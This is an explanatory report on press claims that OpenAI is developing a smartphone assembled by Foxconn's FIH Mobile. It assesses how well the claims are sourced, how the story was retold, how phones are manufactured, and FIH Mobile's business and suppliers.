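# OpenAI's reported AI phone and its assembly by Foxconn's FIH Mobile

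## OpenAI's device plans and how a phone gets built

In November 2026 Chinese financial media reported that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is developing a smartphone. They wrote, citing unnamed supply-chain sources, that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, has an order to help assemble it. The companies had not confirmed the order, according to SmartArena's *Telefón OpenAI má údajne montovať FIH Mobile* (2026).

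Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had sold no hardware under its own name. People use ChatGPT on phones and computers made by other companies, which decide what an app may see and do. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive, thinks this explains OpenAI's interest in devices. Edwards (2026) reported in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* that Fadell argues privacy rules stop OpenAI from reading context data on the iPhone, and that a companion gadget would let the company collect such data itself.

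*OpenAI首款AI硬件或于年底启动出货* (王, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, summarises a related case for a phone made by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities. Kuo argues that only a company in full control of both the operating system and the hardware can offer a complete AI agent service. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using other programs and services on the user's behalf. He also argues that a phone continuously tracks its owner's situation and will remain one of the best-selling personal devices for the foreseeable future. Fadell and Kuo are both outsiders, so their accounts of OpenAI's motive are inferences.

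### The purchase of io Products

OpenAI's own account begins with *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025), published on 21 May 2025, which announced that io Products would merge with OpenAI. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Jony Ive led the design of the iMac, the iPod, the iPhone and the Apple Watch, left Apple in 2019 and set up LoveFrom, an independent design studio. Their teams had been working together quietly since 2023, and in 2024 Ive founded io with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan, all former Apple colleagues.

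The merger closed on 9 July 2025, at a reported price of $6.5 billion. Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. LoveFrom stayed independent and took on "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI", according to the letter. The other three founders joined the staff, along with about 50 engineers, designers and researchers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal*.

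According to *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 雷科技 that draws mostly on earlier press reports, Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He spent about 25 years at Apple, where he ran product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch. Hankey, who took over industrial design at Apple after Ive left, handles industrial design at OpenAI, and Cannon manages the supply chain. Peter Welinder, who came from OpenAI's new-products group rather than Apple, ranks above all three. Ive reportedly still has the final say on most design choices.

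The group has grown quickly, from about 55 people at the time of the purchase to more than 400 in July 2026, according to Fortune. In November, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the project had leased about 115,000 more square feet of offices in the city. A team of that size could plausibly work on several products at once, so its size is weak evidence for any particular one.

### The screenless speaker

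By all accounts, the product closest to sale is a portable speaker with a camera and no display. Nearly every detail about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in July and August 2026. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays the July story, in which the speaker uses its camera and other sensors to read its surroundings, runs on a rechargeable battery so the owner can carry it from room to room, and has mechanical parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. It would answer questions, play media, control appliances, respond to messages and learn about its owner from their emails. People inside OpenAI apparently don't call it a speaker and prefer to describe it as a computer built for AI.

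The August story described the device as a metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck, with lights that come on when it is listening, and it is expected to cost between $300 and $400, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*. 雷科技 points out that because the device has no screen, its owner cannot glance at it to check what it is taking in or doing, as they could with a phone.

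Reported dates have stayed fairly steady. In February 2026, The Information reported that the speaker would come out in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July, Bloomberg's sources expected OpenAI to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though Horne relayed a warning that this could change (*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, 2026). On 19 November, 王 reported from supply-chain sources that shipments may start by the end of 2026. That fits a 2027 release, since units leave the factory well before they go on sale.

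### Other devices

Only one OpenAI device is on the market. The rest of this list comes from leaks, and some items may be experiments that never become products.

- **Codex Micro** is a $230 keypad for controlling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has 13 mechanical switches, a dial and a joystick; OpenAI developed it with the keyboard maker Work Louder, and it reached customers in July 2026.
- **Earbuds** appeared in reports in January 2026 under the code name Sweetpea. Tan had told a court in 2025 that OpenAI's first prototype was neither worn nor placed in the ear, which rules earbuds out as the first device but not as a later one.
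- **Glasses** were under consideration in February 2026, according to The Information, and 雷科技 gives 2028 as the earliest likely year for producing them in quantity.
- **A smart lamp** was in development at the same date, again according to The Information.
- **A pin and a voice recorder** have both turned up in leaks, with little detail.
- **A pen** was the form that some earlier reports gave to the first device.

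OpenAI has said much less. Greg Brockman, its president, said in a July 2026 interview that the company is working on a "family of devices" that is "coming soon", but would not say what form they take. *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) reports both this and an earlier remark by Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, that the first device was "on track" for an unveiling in the second half of 2026. OpenAI also states in its job advertisements that it is developing a new generation of AI consumer devices, with openings in embedded hardware, operating systems, cameras, manufacturing and supply chain, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场 富士康旗下富智康获整机组装订单* (2026). OpenAI would need all of those skills to build a phone, but it would also need them to build a speaker with a camera.

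OpenAI had not announced the speaker or a phone by early December 2026, which left it less than a month to meet Lehane's date.

### Three products that coverage runs together

Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from the word "first". OpenAI's first hardware is the Codex Micro. Its first consumer device, if Bloomberg's sources are right, will be the screenless speaker in 2027. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a later product, which could launch in late 2027 or 2028. A story that the "first OpenAI device" ships at the end of 2026 is therefore not evidence that a phone is about to appear.

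Bloomberg is also the source for the mobile AI device. According to TechSpot's summary, OpenAI intends the speaker to be the first of a family of devices and hopes eventually to build hardware that can replace today's smartphones. No form, supplier or date is given for that hardware. The phone in the supply-chain reports could be an attempt at it, but Bloomberg, at least as TechSpot relays it, does not say that they are the same device, and hardware that replaces the smartphone need not be a smartphone. Journalists add to the confusion by also calling the speaker "mobile", meaning only that its owner can carry it around the house.

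### The proposal to Samsung

A report from South Korea in the same month made OpenAI's device plans even less clear. On 31 October 2026, Altman spoke to more than 50 presidents of Samsung companies at a training centre in Yongin. The newspaper Financial News later obtained a record of the questions and answers, and 임 and 박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 "삼성과 포스트 스마트폰 만들고 싶다"*, reported that Altman said he wanted to build a device in close cooperation with Samsung. Asked what kind of device would become people's AI companion, he said it would be the next version of the smartphone. In his description, AI, rather than apps, would take the initiative in managing a person's physical and digital life while intruding as little as possible. He said he found AI glasses uncomfortable because they put technology between two people who are talking.

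The meeting certainly took place. *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention* (Nam, 2026) described it the next day, citing both companies, and reported that Altman handed out Codex Micro keypads. The article does not mention a joint device, however, and adds that OpenAI had yet to confirm its product plans. The proposal therefore rests on one newspaper's account of the meeting. That account is better evidence than a rumour from a parts maker because it reports a named person's words on a known occasion, but it shows only that the speaker wanted a joint device. Financial News reported no agreement and left open whether Samsung would take part.

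It is also unclear whether the joint device would be a phone. The Korean headline says Altman wants to make a "post-smartphone" with Samsung, but in the published answers he discusses the joint device and the next version of the smartphone in separate remarks. The reporters themselves add that OpenAI is preparing a device for 2027 and that a screenless speaker is the most likely candidate. A day later, Qué!'s *Sam Altman busca en Samsung la fábrica del sucesor del smartphone* (2026) combined these points into a claim that Altman did not make in the published answers, that he wants Samsung to manufacture the screenless speaker and that the speaker is meant to retire the mobile phone in 2027.

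Samsung could supply parts for the phone even if FIH Mobile assembles it. Samsung makes memory chips and processors, and in October 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI that covers memory for data centres. Nam also mentions reports from earlier in 2026 that Samsung might supply processors for OpenAI's devices.

### From design to sale

Three kinds of company share the work of making a phone. The brand, here OpenAI, decides what the product is, owns the design, pays for development and sells the phone under its own name. A contract manufacturer builds the product for the brand, as Foxconn does with Apple's iPhone. A component supplier makes parts such as speakers, camera modules or metal frames. Some companies both build devices and supply parts. 王 reports that the Chinese company Luxshare builds the whole screenless speaker and also supplies core components for it.

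The brand starts by writing a specification that covers the phone's size, screen, battery life, cameras, software and the price it hopes to charge. Its engineers turn this into drawings and a list of parts with a target cost for each. These choices involve trade-offs, because a larger battery makes the phone thicker and a better camera leaves less money for other parts.

The brand chooses the main chip next, or even alongside the specification, because the circuit board layout, cooling, battery drain and low-level software all depend on it. A custom chip can take years from first design to delivery. The brand then picks its component suppliers, often two for an important part, so that trouble at one factory doesn't stop the project. It also picks a contract manufacturer, preferably early, since the people who will run the assembly line can often spot parts that are too fiddly to fit at speed.

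Trial builds follow, usually in three rounds. In the engineering round, the factory makes a small batch to check whether the design works. In the design round, it builds phones close to the final form, and engineers drop, heat and soak them and test their radios. Regulators and mobile networks also need to approve the phone. The production round uses the real assembly line to check whether ordinary workers and machines can build the phone quickly with few rejects. A bad result in any round can send the team back to change a part, which is one reason dates for unannounced phones often slip.

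Mass production is the stage at which the factory builds units for sale. Its last step is final assembly (整机组装 in the Chinese reports), in which workers and machines put finished components together into a complete, tested phone. FIH Mobile would reportedly take part in this step. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI’s Reported AI Phone*, writes that the company will "help assemble" the phone, so there may be a second assembler. Knowing who has an assembly order also gives little information about who designed the phone or who makes its parts, and a brand can place an order, or move it elsewhere, long before mass production begins.

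The launch is the date when customers can first buy the product. Mass production has to start earlier, commonly by weeks or a few months, to stock warehouses and shops. The unveiling can also come before the launch. Apple showed the first iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it at the end of June. Forecasts for the OpenAI phone refer to different stages. Kuo's April 2026 estimate of 2028 was for mass production, while Keverenge gives late 2027 or 2028 for the launch.

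## What the reports said and how well they are sourced

Reports of the phone began in late April 2026, almost seven months before anyone connected it with FIH Mobile. Kuo wrote on X that his latest supplier checks showed OpenAI working on a smartphone. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Reportedly Working on an AI Smartphone to Rival iPhone*, he named MediaTek and Qualcomm as the chip partners and Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturing partner, and put mass production in 2028. He expected OpenAI to settle the chip specifications and the remaining suppliers by late 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. Earlier reports had said that the company had no plans for a phone, so MacRumors treated the post as a reversal. On the same day, Altman wrote on X that the moment seemed right to "seriously rethink" the design of operating systems and user interfaces, which is as consistent with new laptop software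 as with a phone.

On 5 May Kuo said that mass production could begin as early as the first half of 2027, at least six months sooner than he had estimated about a week earlier. That month he also listed specifications for the phone and estimated how many units OpenAI might ship.

The November reports came within 14 hours of each other. At 23:08 Beijing time on the 18th, 王 and a colleague at National Business Daily cited an unnamed person in the supply chain who said Luxshare was working with OpenAI on several products but had not taken on assembly of the phone, perhaps because of how it wanted to allocate its resources. The Chinese word for "perhaps" (或) comes just before the reason, so the source seems to have been less sure of the reason than of Luxshare's not assembling the phone. The reporters did not say which company was assembling it instead. Most of the rest of their report repeated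 what Kuo had said in April.

Securities Times' *OpenAI进军手机领域 富士康旗下富智康集团获组装订单* (2026), published around midday on the 19th, started the international coverage. Securities Times is a financial newspaper run by the People's Daily, and it labelled the four-sentence story an exclusive. It reported that FIH Mobile had obtained an order for OpenAI's phone project and would take part in the final assembly of "the related products". It added that the phone, if it reached the market, might compete more directly with existing brands over how people interact with AI. The newspaper said it had not yet learned the product design, the size of the order or the production schedule.

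Without a size or a schedule, "order" could mean anything from a contract to build trial units to a commitment to make millions of phones. Securities Times also didn't identify its source, writing only that its reporter had learned the news "from the supply chain", which could mean one person or several, at FIH Mobile or at a rival.

The last of the main reports, 财联社's *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市* (2026), appeared at 12:56. Cailian Press, as the Chinese financial news agency is known in English, cited someone in the core of the consumer electronics supply chain. It repeated the claim about FIH Mobile and added that the phone could launch in late 2027 or 2028, and that Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies were among the companies involved in components and other parts of the work.

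### Whether the reports are independent

The wording of the reports in Cailian Press and Securities Times makes it doubtful that they drew on two separate sources, as they appear to. Their sentences about the order differ only in how they label FIH Mobile, with one giving the company's stock code and the other its English abbreviation. The rest is identical, character for character, including the vague phrase "the related products" (相关产品), which is an odd choice when the subject is a single phone. Two reporters who had separately interviewed two people would be unlikely to write the same sentence.

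Cailian Press could have seen the earlier text, because its sister newspaper STAR Market Daily republished it at 12:19, 37 minutes before Cailian's own report appeared. The Cailian reporter may have called a contact, who confirmed the story, and then reused the published sentence. That contact would be a second source, though possibly one who had just read the news. Both reporters may instead have received the same written message from the same person. Or the contact may have supplied only the launch window and the list of suppliers, while the sentence about the order came straight from Securities Times. The published texts don't show which of these happened, so it is safest to count the two as one report of the order, with perhaps a little extra support.

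The launch window and the supplier list come only from Cailian Press, which got them from a single person. The window may be partly based on Kuo's estimates, since "late 2027 or 2028" roughly covers the range implied by his May and April estimates.

National Business Daily's report is more likely to be independent. It came out about 13 hours before the Securities Times report, so it can't have been copied from there, and it made a different claim, that Luxshare is not assembling the phone. The report is some evidence for that claim, which is consistent with FIH Mobile having the order, but it isn't evidence that FIH Mobile is the assembler. 王 published a longer article on OpenAI's hardware at 12:40 on the 19th, after the news about FIH Mobile had broken, and that article repeats the Luxshare claim without mentioning FIH Mobile.

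All the other reports published that day were repeats. Yicai, a business news outlet, carried the Securities Times text at 12:18 and credited it clearly at the start. At 12:26 National Business Daily ran the same text but left in the words "the reporter learned from the supply chain" and credited Securities Times only in brackets at the end. A reader who skipped the brackets would think the newspaper's own reporter had confirmed the order.

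These copies add no evidence, because an editor would have copied the story whether or not the original source was right. Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper like Securities Times is four times as likely to print such a story when it is true as when it is false. Someone who began at even odds should then think the order 80% likely. Fifty copies of that report would leave the figure at 80%, while a second report of the same quality from an unconnected source would raise it to about 94%.

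### How the claims changed in the retelling

Chinese outlets were already making the claims more definite before the story spread outside China. National Business Daily ran its item on the 18th under a hashtag saying that Luxshare had not taken on OpenAI's "phone business". Without the word "assembly", the hashtag implies that Luxshare would not make parts either, but Cailian Press reported the opposite the next day. Cailian Press's own headline gave only the earliest date in its reported window, saying that the phone could go on sale as soon as 2027. On 凤凰网, a large news portal, the headline on a copy of the Securities Times report stated without qualification that Foxconn had won an assembly order.

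The technology desk of 凤凰网 published a more cautious rewrite of the story. It said the list of suppliers would remain uncertain until the companies disclosed it, and read the news as a sign that OpenAI might be changing which company does what. 雷科技 was less cautious, arguing that the switch from Luxshare to FIH Mobile was further evidence that OpenAI's phone plan had reached the stage of working with suppliers. This argument assumes that the new report is true, which is still in question.

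English-language readers mostly learned of the story from Keverenge at Android Authority, who found the Securities Times report through an X user's post and published her article that evening, Beijing time. She clearly stated that OpenAI and Foxconn had not confirmed the order, but her article changed the original claims in three ways. It changed "from the supply chain" to "supply chain sources", in the plural. It described FIH Mobile as having an order to assemble the phone, which sounds like the whole job, rather than as taking part in the assembly. And the title shown in browsers and search engines says that OpenAI "reportedly picks Foxconn", which turns a claim about one subsidiary's share of the work into a claim that OpenAI chose the whole group.

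Four days later Ofonagoro kept the more accurate "help assemble" but told readers to expect the device "next year", although he had just given Cailian's window, which runs to the end of 2028. The Ukrainian site InternetUA made the boldest claim. Its headline, *Foxconn почала підготовку до виробництва першого смартфона OpenAI* (2026), says that Foxconn has begun preparing to produce the phone. Neither Securities Times nor Cailian Press reported any preparation, and Securities Times had said that it did not know the production schedule. InternetUA also weakened one of the claims, writing that Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC could join the project, although Cailian Press had described them as taking part.

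### Kuo as a source

The November reports cite only anonymous sources, so Kuo is the main person to have put his own name to the claim that OpenAI is building a phone. He made his reputation by forecasting unreleased Apple products. Analysts like him ask people at component suppliers and factories what a customer has ordered, how many and for when. A camera module maker may know that a customer wants five million of an unusual size next spring without knowing what they are for, so the analyst infers the product from many such details. Clients of the analyst's firm then use the result to decide which suppliers' shares to buy. Kuo's April post follows this pattern, arguing that Luxshare could benefit substantially from an early place in the project.

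The method can detect real products long before a company announces them, since factories need parts early. It is less reliable on whether and when a product will go on sale, because brands ask several suppliers for quotes, cancel prototypes and move orders, and a supplier may be the last to hear. Reports about OpenAI's suppliers have reversed before. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China's Luxshare to Foxconn* relayed a claim that Foxconn would be the only maker of the first device, but 王 now names Luxshare.

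AppleTrack, a website that used to check Apple rumours against the finished products, found Kuo right about three-quarters of the time. That is good for this kind of work, but the score counts a correct guess about a port the same as one about a new product line. His individual forecasts are more informative. In January 2021 he described a redesigned MacBook Pro with more ports and no Touch Bar, and Apple released it that October. In August 2021 he expected the iPhone 13 to have a satellite link, which arrived a year later on the iPhone 14. In 2018 he forecast an Apple car for 2023 to 2025, but Apple gave up on the car in 2024. In this small sample, he is more reliable about what a company is working on than about when, or whether, it will go on sale.

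It is too early to judge Kuo's record on OpenAI's hardware, because the company has sold only a keypad. His estimates for the phone look unsettled, given how far the production date moved between April and May. His claim that Luxshare was the exclusive manufacturing partner is also hard to reconcile with the November reports. He may have been wrong, or OpenAI may have changed its plans. His claim and the November reports could also both be partly right. According to National Business Daily, Kuo called Luxshare the exclusive partner for "system co-design and manufacturing", so Luxshare could in principle keep the design work and some of the manufacturing while FIH Mobile does the final assembly.

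### What the companies have said

Cailian Press asked Foxconn about the order but had received no reply when it published. If the reporter asked only after the Securities Times story came out, Foxconn had little more than half an hour to answer, at lunchtime, so its silence means very little. Securities Times did not report asking any of the companies for comment.

By early December the press had carried no confirmation or denial from OpenAI, Foxconn, FIH Mobile or Luxshare. FIH Mobile is listed in Hong Kong, where listed companies must disclose information likely to move their share price materially. A filing there about the order would be stronger evidence than all the press reports combined, because directors answer to regulators for false statements. The lack of a filing would be much weaker evidence against the order, because a manufacturing contract can be too small to need an announcement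 and brands usually require their suppliers to keep quiet about unreleased products.

The companies have made two statements that may relate to the phone. In one, Luxshare's chief operating officer, Li Bin, told investors in August 2026 that customised products for an overseas AI model company were progressing very efficiently and would contribute clearly to results in 2027. 雷科技, which found the remark in Luxshare's published record of the meeting, takes the customer to be OpenAI. That is a reasonable guess, but Li did not name the customer or mention a phone, and the timing fits the screenless speaker better.

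The other came nine months earlier, in November 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Foxconn. Foxconn would build equipment for AI data centres at its US factories. OpenAI gets early access to evaluate the equipment and an option to buy it, but the initial agreement included no purchase commitment. The collaboration shows that OpenAI is willing to work with Foxconn and perhaps makes a phone order a little more plausible, but it is not evidence that one exists.

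### The rise in FIH Mobile's shares

FIH Mobile's shares jumped on the news in afternoon trading and were up more than 6%, according to 财闻's *OpenAI进军手机领域，富士康旗下公司直线拉升涨超6%* (2026). That figure was recorded during the session, and the shares may have closed higher or lower.

The item dates the jump to 18 November, which is almost certainly a mistake for the 19th. 财闻 says the rise followed the news of the assembly order, and that news first appeared shortly before 12:18 on the 19th. The National Business Daily report from the evening of the 18th can't explain a rise that day, because it came out seven hours after the Hong Kong market closed and did not mention FIH Mobile. The trading hours also fit the 19th, since the exchange closes for lunch from noon to one o'clock and investors who read the Securities Times report when it came out could first buy at the start of the afternoon session.

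The rise does not confirm the order, because the buyers had most likely read the same four sentences as everyone else and needed only to think the order might be real. If a confirmed order would make FIH Mobile worth 15% more, and investors thought it 40% likely, the shares should rise by 6%. They should also rise by 6% if investors thought the order 20% likely but expected it to make the company worth 30% more. Some buyers will have had no view on the order and simply expected others to push the price up. An unexplained jump before the report appeared would have been more interesting, since it might have meant that someone already knew about the order.

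## FIH Mobile and the other companies named as suppliers

FIH Mobile (stock code 2038 in Hong Kong) is the part of Foxconn that builds phones for brands other than Apple. It dates from 2003, listed in Hong Kong in 2005 and was called Foxconn International Holdings until 2013. Foxconn, whose legal name is Hon Hai, held about 64% of its shares in December 2025, according to FilingReader (2025).

Other Foxconn subsidiaries make its iPhones, at a vast plant in Zhengzhou, in central China, and at newer ones in southern India. A headline that gives the OpenAI order to "the iPhone manufacturer" therefore names the right group but misleads readers about the factory. FIH Mobile is also small by Foxconn's standards. The parent's revenue from January to September 2026 was NT$7.66 trillion, according to Hon Hai's *FY 2026Q3 has been approved by the BOD* (2026), and FIH Mobile's was roughly 2% of that.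 Most of the excitement at Foxconn is about its other businesses. 李 (2026), in *富士康第三季利潤飆34% 超預期*, reported that the group attributed a 34% rise in quarterly profit to strong demand for AI.

### What FIH Mobile builds, and for whom

Motorola and Nokia were early customers, and Xiaomi came later. In 2016, FIH Mobile and the Finnish company HMD Global agreed to pay Microsoft $350 million for parts of its Nokia-branded basic-phone business, including a factory in Vietnam. FIH Mobile still owns about 14% of HMD, according to its *Announcement of Unaudited Interim Results* for the first half of 2026.

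Of FIH Mobile's current customers, the most similar to OpenAI is one it describes only as a major US-based internet company. FIH Mobile builds that company's premium smartphones in China, Vietnam and India and provides engineering support. The description fits Google, which sells Pixel phones. If so, FIH Mobile has already helped an American software company sell a high-end phone without owning a factory, which is much the same service OpenAI would need.

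FIH Mobile also designs and builds phones for Sharp, mostly cheap ones, and makes e-readers, tablets and smart speakers that its parent resells to American customers. Outside consumer electronics, it makes communication units for cars, electronic shelf labels for shops and robots that sort recycling. It has been giving up its least profitable phone work, and in an August 2026 announcement it listed AI smartphones and "new, innovative devices equipped with AI chips" among its opportunities. The announcement does not mention OpenAI. An OpenAI phone would suit FIH Mobile's plan, but almost any phone manufacturer could have listed the same opportunities in 2026.

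### Revenue, profit and staff

FIH Mobile's revenue fell from $9.4 billion in 2022 to $5.7 billion in 2024, then rose to $6.66 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *FIH Mobile Income Statement* (2026). MT Newswires' *FIH Mobile Returns to Profitability in 2025* reports a profit of $52.7 million in 2025, after a loss of $20.3 million the year before. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the products, was $205 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *FIH Mobile FY2025 profit before tax jumps 1,401% to USD 82.5 million*. That is a thin margin of about three cents per dollar of sales, before research, offices, interest and tax.

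FIH Mobile earned $12.2 million on revenue of $2.27 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, its profit for the year had reached $67.0 million on revenue of $5.64 billion, according to 金融界's *富智康集团(02038)前三季度溢利6698.5万美元 同比增加59.16%* (2026), so about four-fifths of the profit came in the third quarter. The second half of the year is usually busier.

FIH Mobile's five largest customers accounted for 81% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, counting Foxconn and Sharp as one customer. Bamboo Works' *Memory chip shortage* gives an earlier figure of nearly 87%. A large new phone customer would therefore matter a good deal to FIH Mobile, but the added revenue would depend on the contract as well as the number of phones. Take a hypothetical OpenAI order for a million phones. If FIH Mobile bought the parts and billed $400 a phone, the order would bring in $400 million, or 6%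 of its 2025 revenue. If OpenAI bought the parts and paid FIH Mobile $15 a phone for the work, it would bring in $15 million, or about 0.2%. Both arrangements are common in the industry, and the profit could be similar.

FIH Mobile employed 48,016 people at the end of June 2026, up from 32,142 six months earlier. About three-quarters of the growth was in Vietnam, where its workforce rose from 9,000 to more than 21,000. The company's inventory almost tripled over the same period, to $2.1 billion. These increases can be explained without an OpenAI phone, since the company was entering its busy season and had just begun full production for a new customer in what it calls smart mobility devices. A factory also has no reason to hire assembly workers in the spring of 2026 for a phone that would enter mass production in 2027 at the earliest. The hiring does show that FIH Mobile can staff a large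 new project in Vietnam within months.

### How a factory assembles a phone

The work begins with inspectors checking samples from each delivery of parts to see, for example, whether the metal frames are flat and the camera modules focus. They also scan the batch codes so the factory can trace a faulty phone to a particular supplier and day. The assembly line needs every part, so a shortage of one cheap connector can stop it.

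Circuit boards are assembled before final assembly, possibly by a different company. A machine spreads solder paste onto each bare board through a stencil, other machines place hundreds of tiny components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Cameras and X-ray machines then check for bad joints. OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), an invitation to companies with American factory sites, lists circuit board assembly, "Final Assembly & Test", tooling and packaging as separate items. FIH Mobile offers both board assembly and full assembly.

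Workers and robots then fix the board, battery, cameras, speakers and vibration motor into the frame, plug in the thin flat cables that connect them, and press the display into place. Glue holds much of a modern phone together, and it has to set under pressure. Mistakes are expensive at this point because opening a sealed phone can ruin its screen. If the phone is meant to resist water, a machine checks the seal with air pressure.

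A newly assembled phone needs calibration because no two radios or cameras are exactly alike. One station measures how strongly the phone transmits at different frequencies and writes a correction into the phone's memory. Other stations calibrate the cameras, microphones, display colours and motion sensors. OpenAI's phone would reportedly rely on its camera to show an AI agent what is happening around the owner, so camera calibration might take longer than usual.

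Machines then test calls, Wi-Fi, touch, sound and charging, and the factory may leave phones running for hours to catch parts that fail early. Workers repair phones that fail or strip them for usable parts. Whether the factory makes money depends largely on the first-pass yield, the share of phones that pass the first time, particularly at margins like FIH Mobile's. Finally, workers load the final software, clean the phone, match its serial number to the label and pack it with its cable.

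### How little "taking part" settles

The wording in Securities Times does not establish whether FIH Mobile would assemble every phone or a small fraction of them. Apple divides iPhone assembly among several companies, including Luxshare and India's Tata, and OpenAI could also divide the work, with FIH Mobile as the backup. But a second assembly line needs its own fixtures, test stations and trained staff, and a brand selling its first phone may not want to pay for two lines, so FIH Mobile could easily be the only assembler.

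The assembly order doesn't show who designs the phone. FIH Mobile sells design services and provides them to Sharp, but OpenAI has several hundred hardware staff and can call on LoveFrom. FIH Mobile's engineers would more likely advise on making the design easier to build, for instance by moving a screw that a robot can't reach. That advice might overlap with Luxshare's work, since Kuo described Luxshare in April as a partner in co-designing the system.

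Production volume is hardest to infer from the order, which may cover only trial phones. Brands usually place a larger order if the trials go well, but they can also take the design, and sometimes the tooling, to another factory.

### Changes of manufacturer

Reports about who builds OpenAI's first consumer device have changed twice. The Information reported in September 2025 that Luxshare had won a contract to assemble at least one OpenAI device. On 3 January 2026, iClarified's *OpenAI Taps Foxconn to Build Jony Ive's AI Device, Drops Chinese Supplier* (2026) relayed a report in Taiwan's United Daily News that OpenAI had moved the work from Luxshare exclusively to Foxconn. TrendForce relayed the same claim from Economic Daily News. The two newspapers belong to the same Taiwanese group, so there was probably only one original report. By November, 王 reported from the supply chain that Luxshare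 was the sole manufacturer of the complete device.

OpenAI may have changed its mind and then changed it back, or the January reports may have been about a different device. iClarified described a device code-named Gumdrop, about the size of an iPod Shuffle, that could be worn around the neck or carried in a pocket and might be shaped like a pen. That doesn't sound like a speaker the size of a hockey puck. OpenAI reportedly had several devices in development, and people at a parts maker might have known only that a small gadget with a microphone and a camera was coming. If they assumed it would be the first to go on sale, Foxconn could have won the order they described without ever having the order for the speaker.

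There has been one change in the phone's reported suppliers. Kuo named Luxshare as the exclusive partner in April 2026, and a July overview by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, carried by 凤凰网, still treated Luxshare as the only manufacturer. On 18 November, National Business Daily reported that Luxshare had not taken on the assembly, and FIH Mobile's name appeared the next day.

In January, a report named Foxconn as the exclusive manufacturer of OpenAI's first device, and in April another named Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturer of the phone. Later reports contradicted the first after ten months and the second after seven. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such reports are later contradicted, and some of the contradiction may come from confusion between products or between design and assembly. Still, they are a reason to treat any named OpenAI manufacturer as provisional until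 production is close.

By that test, the November claim about the speaker is firmer than the one about the phone. Shipments of the speaker may begin by the end of 2026, so its manufacturer must already have a production line, and people at suppliers can see where their parts are going. The phone is much further away, and OpenAI could still move its assembly elsewhere after a bad trial build, a disagreement over price or a new tariff. However, the FIH Mobile report claims only that the company will take part, so it would still be right if Luxshare or another company also assembled the phone. Its timing is also plausible, because Kuo had expected OpenAI to settle its remaining suppliers in late 2026 or early 2027.

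### The component suppliers

Four Chinese companies have been linked to the phone's parts. Cailian Press named three of them on 19 November but did not say what any of them would supply, so their roles are mostly guesswork based on their usual products.

Luxshare is by far the largest of these suppliers. It began with cables and connectors and now also assembles AirPods, Apple Watches and some iPhones. Luxshare-ICT (2026) reports revenue of RMB 332 billion and a profit of RMB 16.6 billion for 2025. Its revenue is about seven times FIH Mobile's. It could supply connectors, wireless charging parts or antennas for OpenAI's phone, and do any design work that remains from the role Kuo described.

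Lingyi iTech mass-produces small precision parts such as metal brackets, shields, adhesive pieces and heat-spreading sheets. It also owns Salcomp, which makes phone chargers. A phone that runs AI models on its own chip will get hot, so Lingyi would be a natural supplier of the cooling parts, but no source has reported this.

AAC Technologies is best known for miniature speakers, microphones and the motors that make phones vibrate. It also makes lenses and metal casings. Its speakers and microphones would suit a phone operated by voice, though ordinary phones need them too.

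Sunny Optical, which makes lenses and camera modules, won orders covering two OpenAI devices, according to the July overview on 凤凰网. The writer thought the orders were probably for camera modules and took them as a sign that at least two OpenAI products were moving forward at once. Cailian Press did not name Sunny in its November list of companies, but it presented the list as examples, so the omission doesn't suggest that Sunny has lost the work.

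Making parts is generally more profitable than assembling them. AAC's gross margin was about 22% in the first half of 2026, against 4% at FIH Mobile. This may help explain why Luxshare, which can do either kind of work, would pass up the assembly while staying involved in other ways. National Business Daily's source suggested that Luxshare wanted to use its resources elsewhere. Luxshare also depends heavily on Apple, which sued OpenAI in July 2026, and may not want to be seen building a rival to the iPhone. This is speculation, and it doesn't fit well with Luxshare's reported work on the speaker.

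### Where the phone might be built

According to the January reports, OpenAI switched to Foxconn because it did not want its device made in China. TrendForce named the United States and Vietnam as the expected manufacturing locations. The claim about avoiding China came from unnamed sources and concerned OpenAI's first device, and nobody has reported the same condition for the phone. If OpenAI does have such a rule, it probably applies only to final assembly, because a phone with parts from Luxshare, Lingyi iTech, AAC and Sunny Optical would contain a lot of Chinese work wherever it was assembled. The rule would not necessarily exclude Luxshare as an assembler, since it has factories in Vietnam.

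FIH Mobile has sites in mainland China, India, Vietnam, Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, so it could meet almost any preference about where the phone is assembled. Vietnam looks the most likely. FIH Mobile already makes phones there for its American internet customer. Most of its recent hiring has been in Vietnam, and most of its spending on equipment has been in Vietnam and mainland China. India is less promising because the company has been shrinking its business there. It can't meet the investment and sales thresholds for government production subsidies, which leaves it at a disadvantage to local rivals. It is expanding in Mexico mainly to make electronics for cars.

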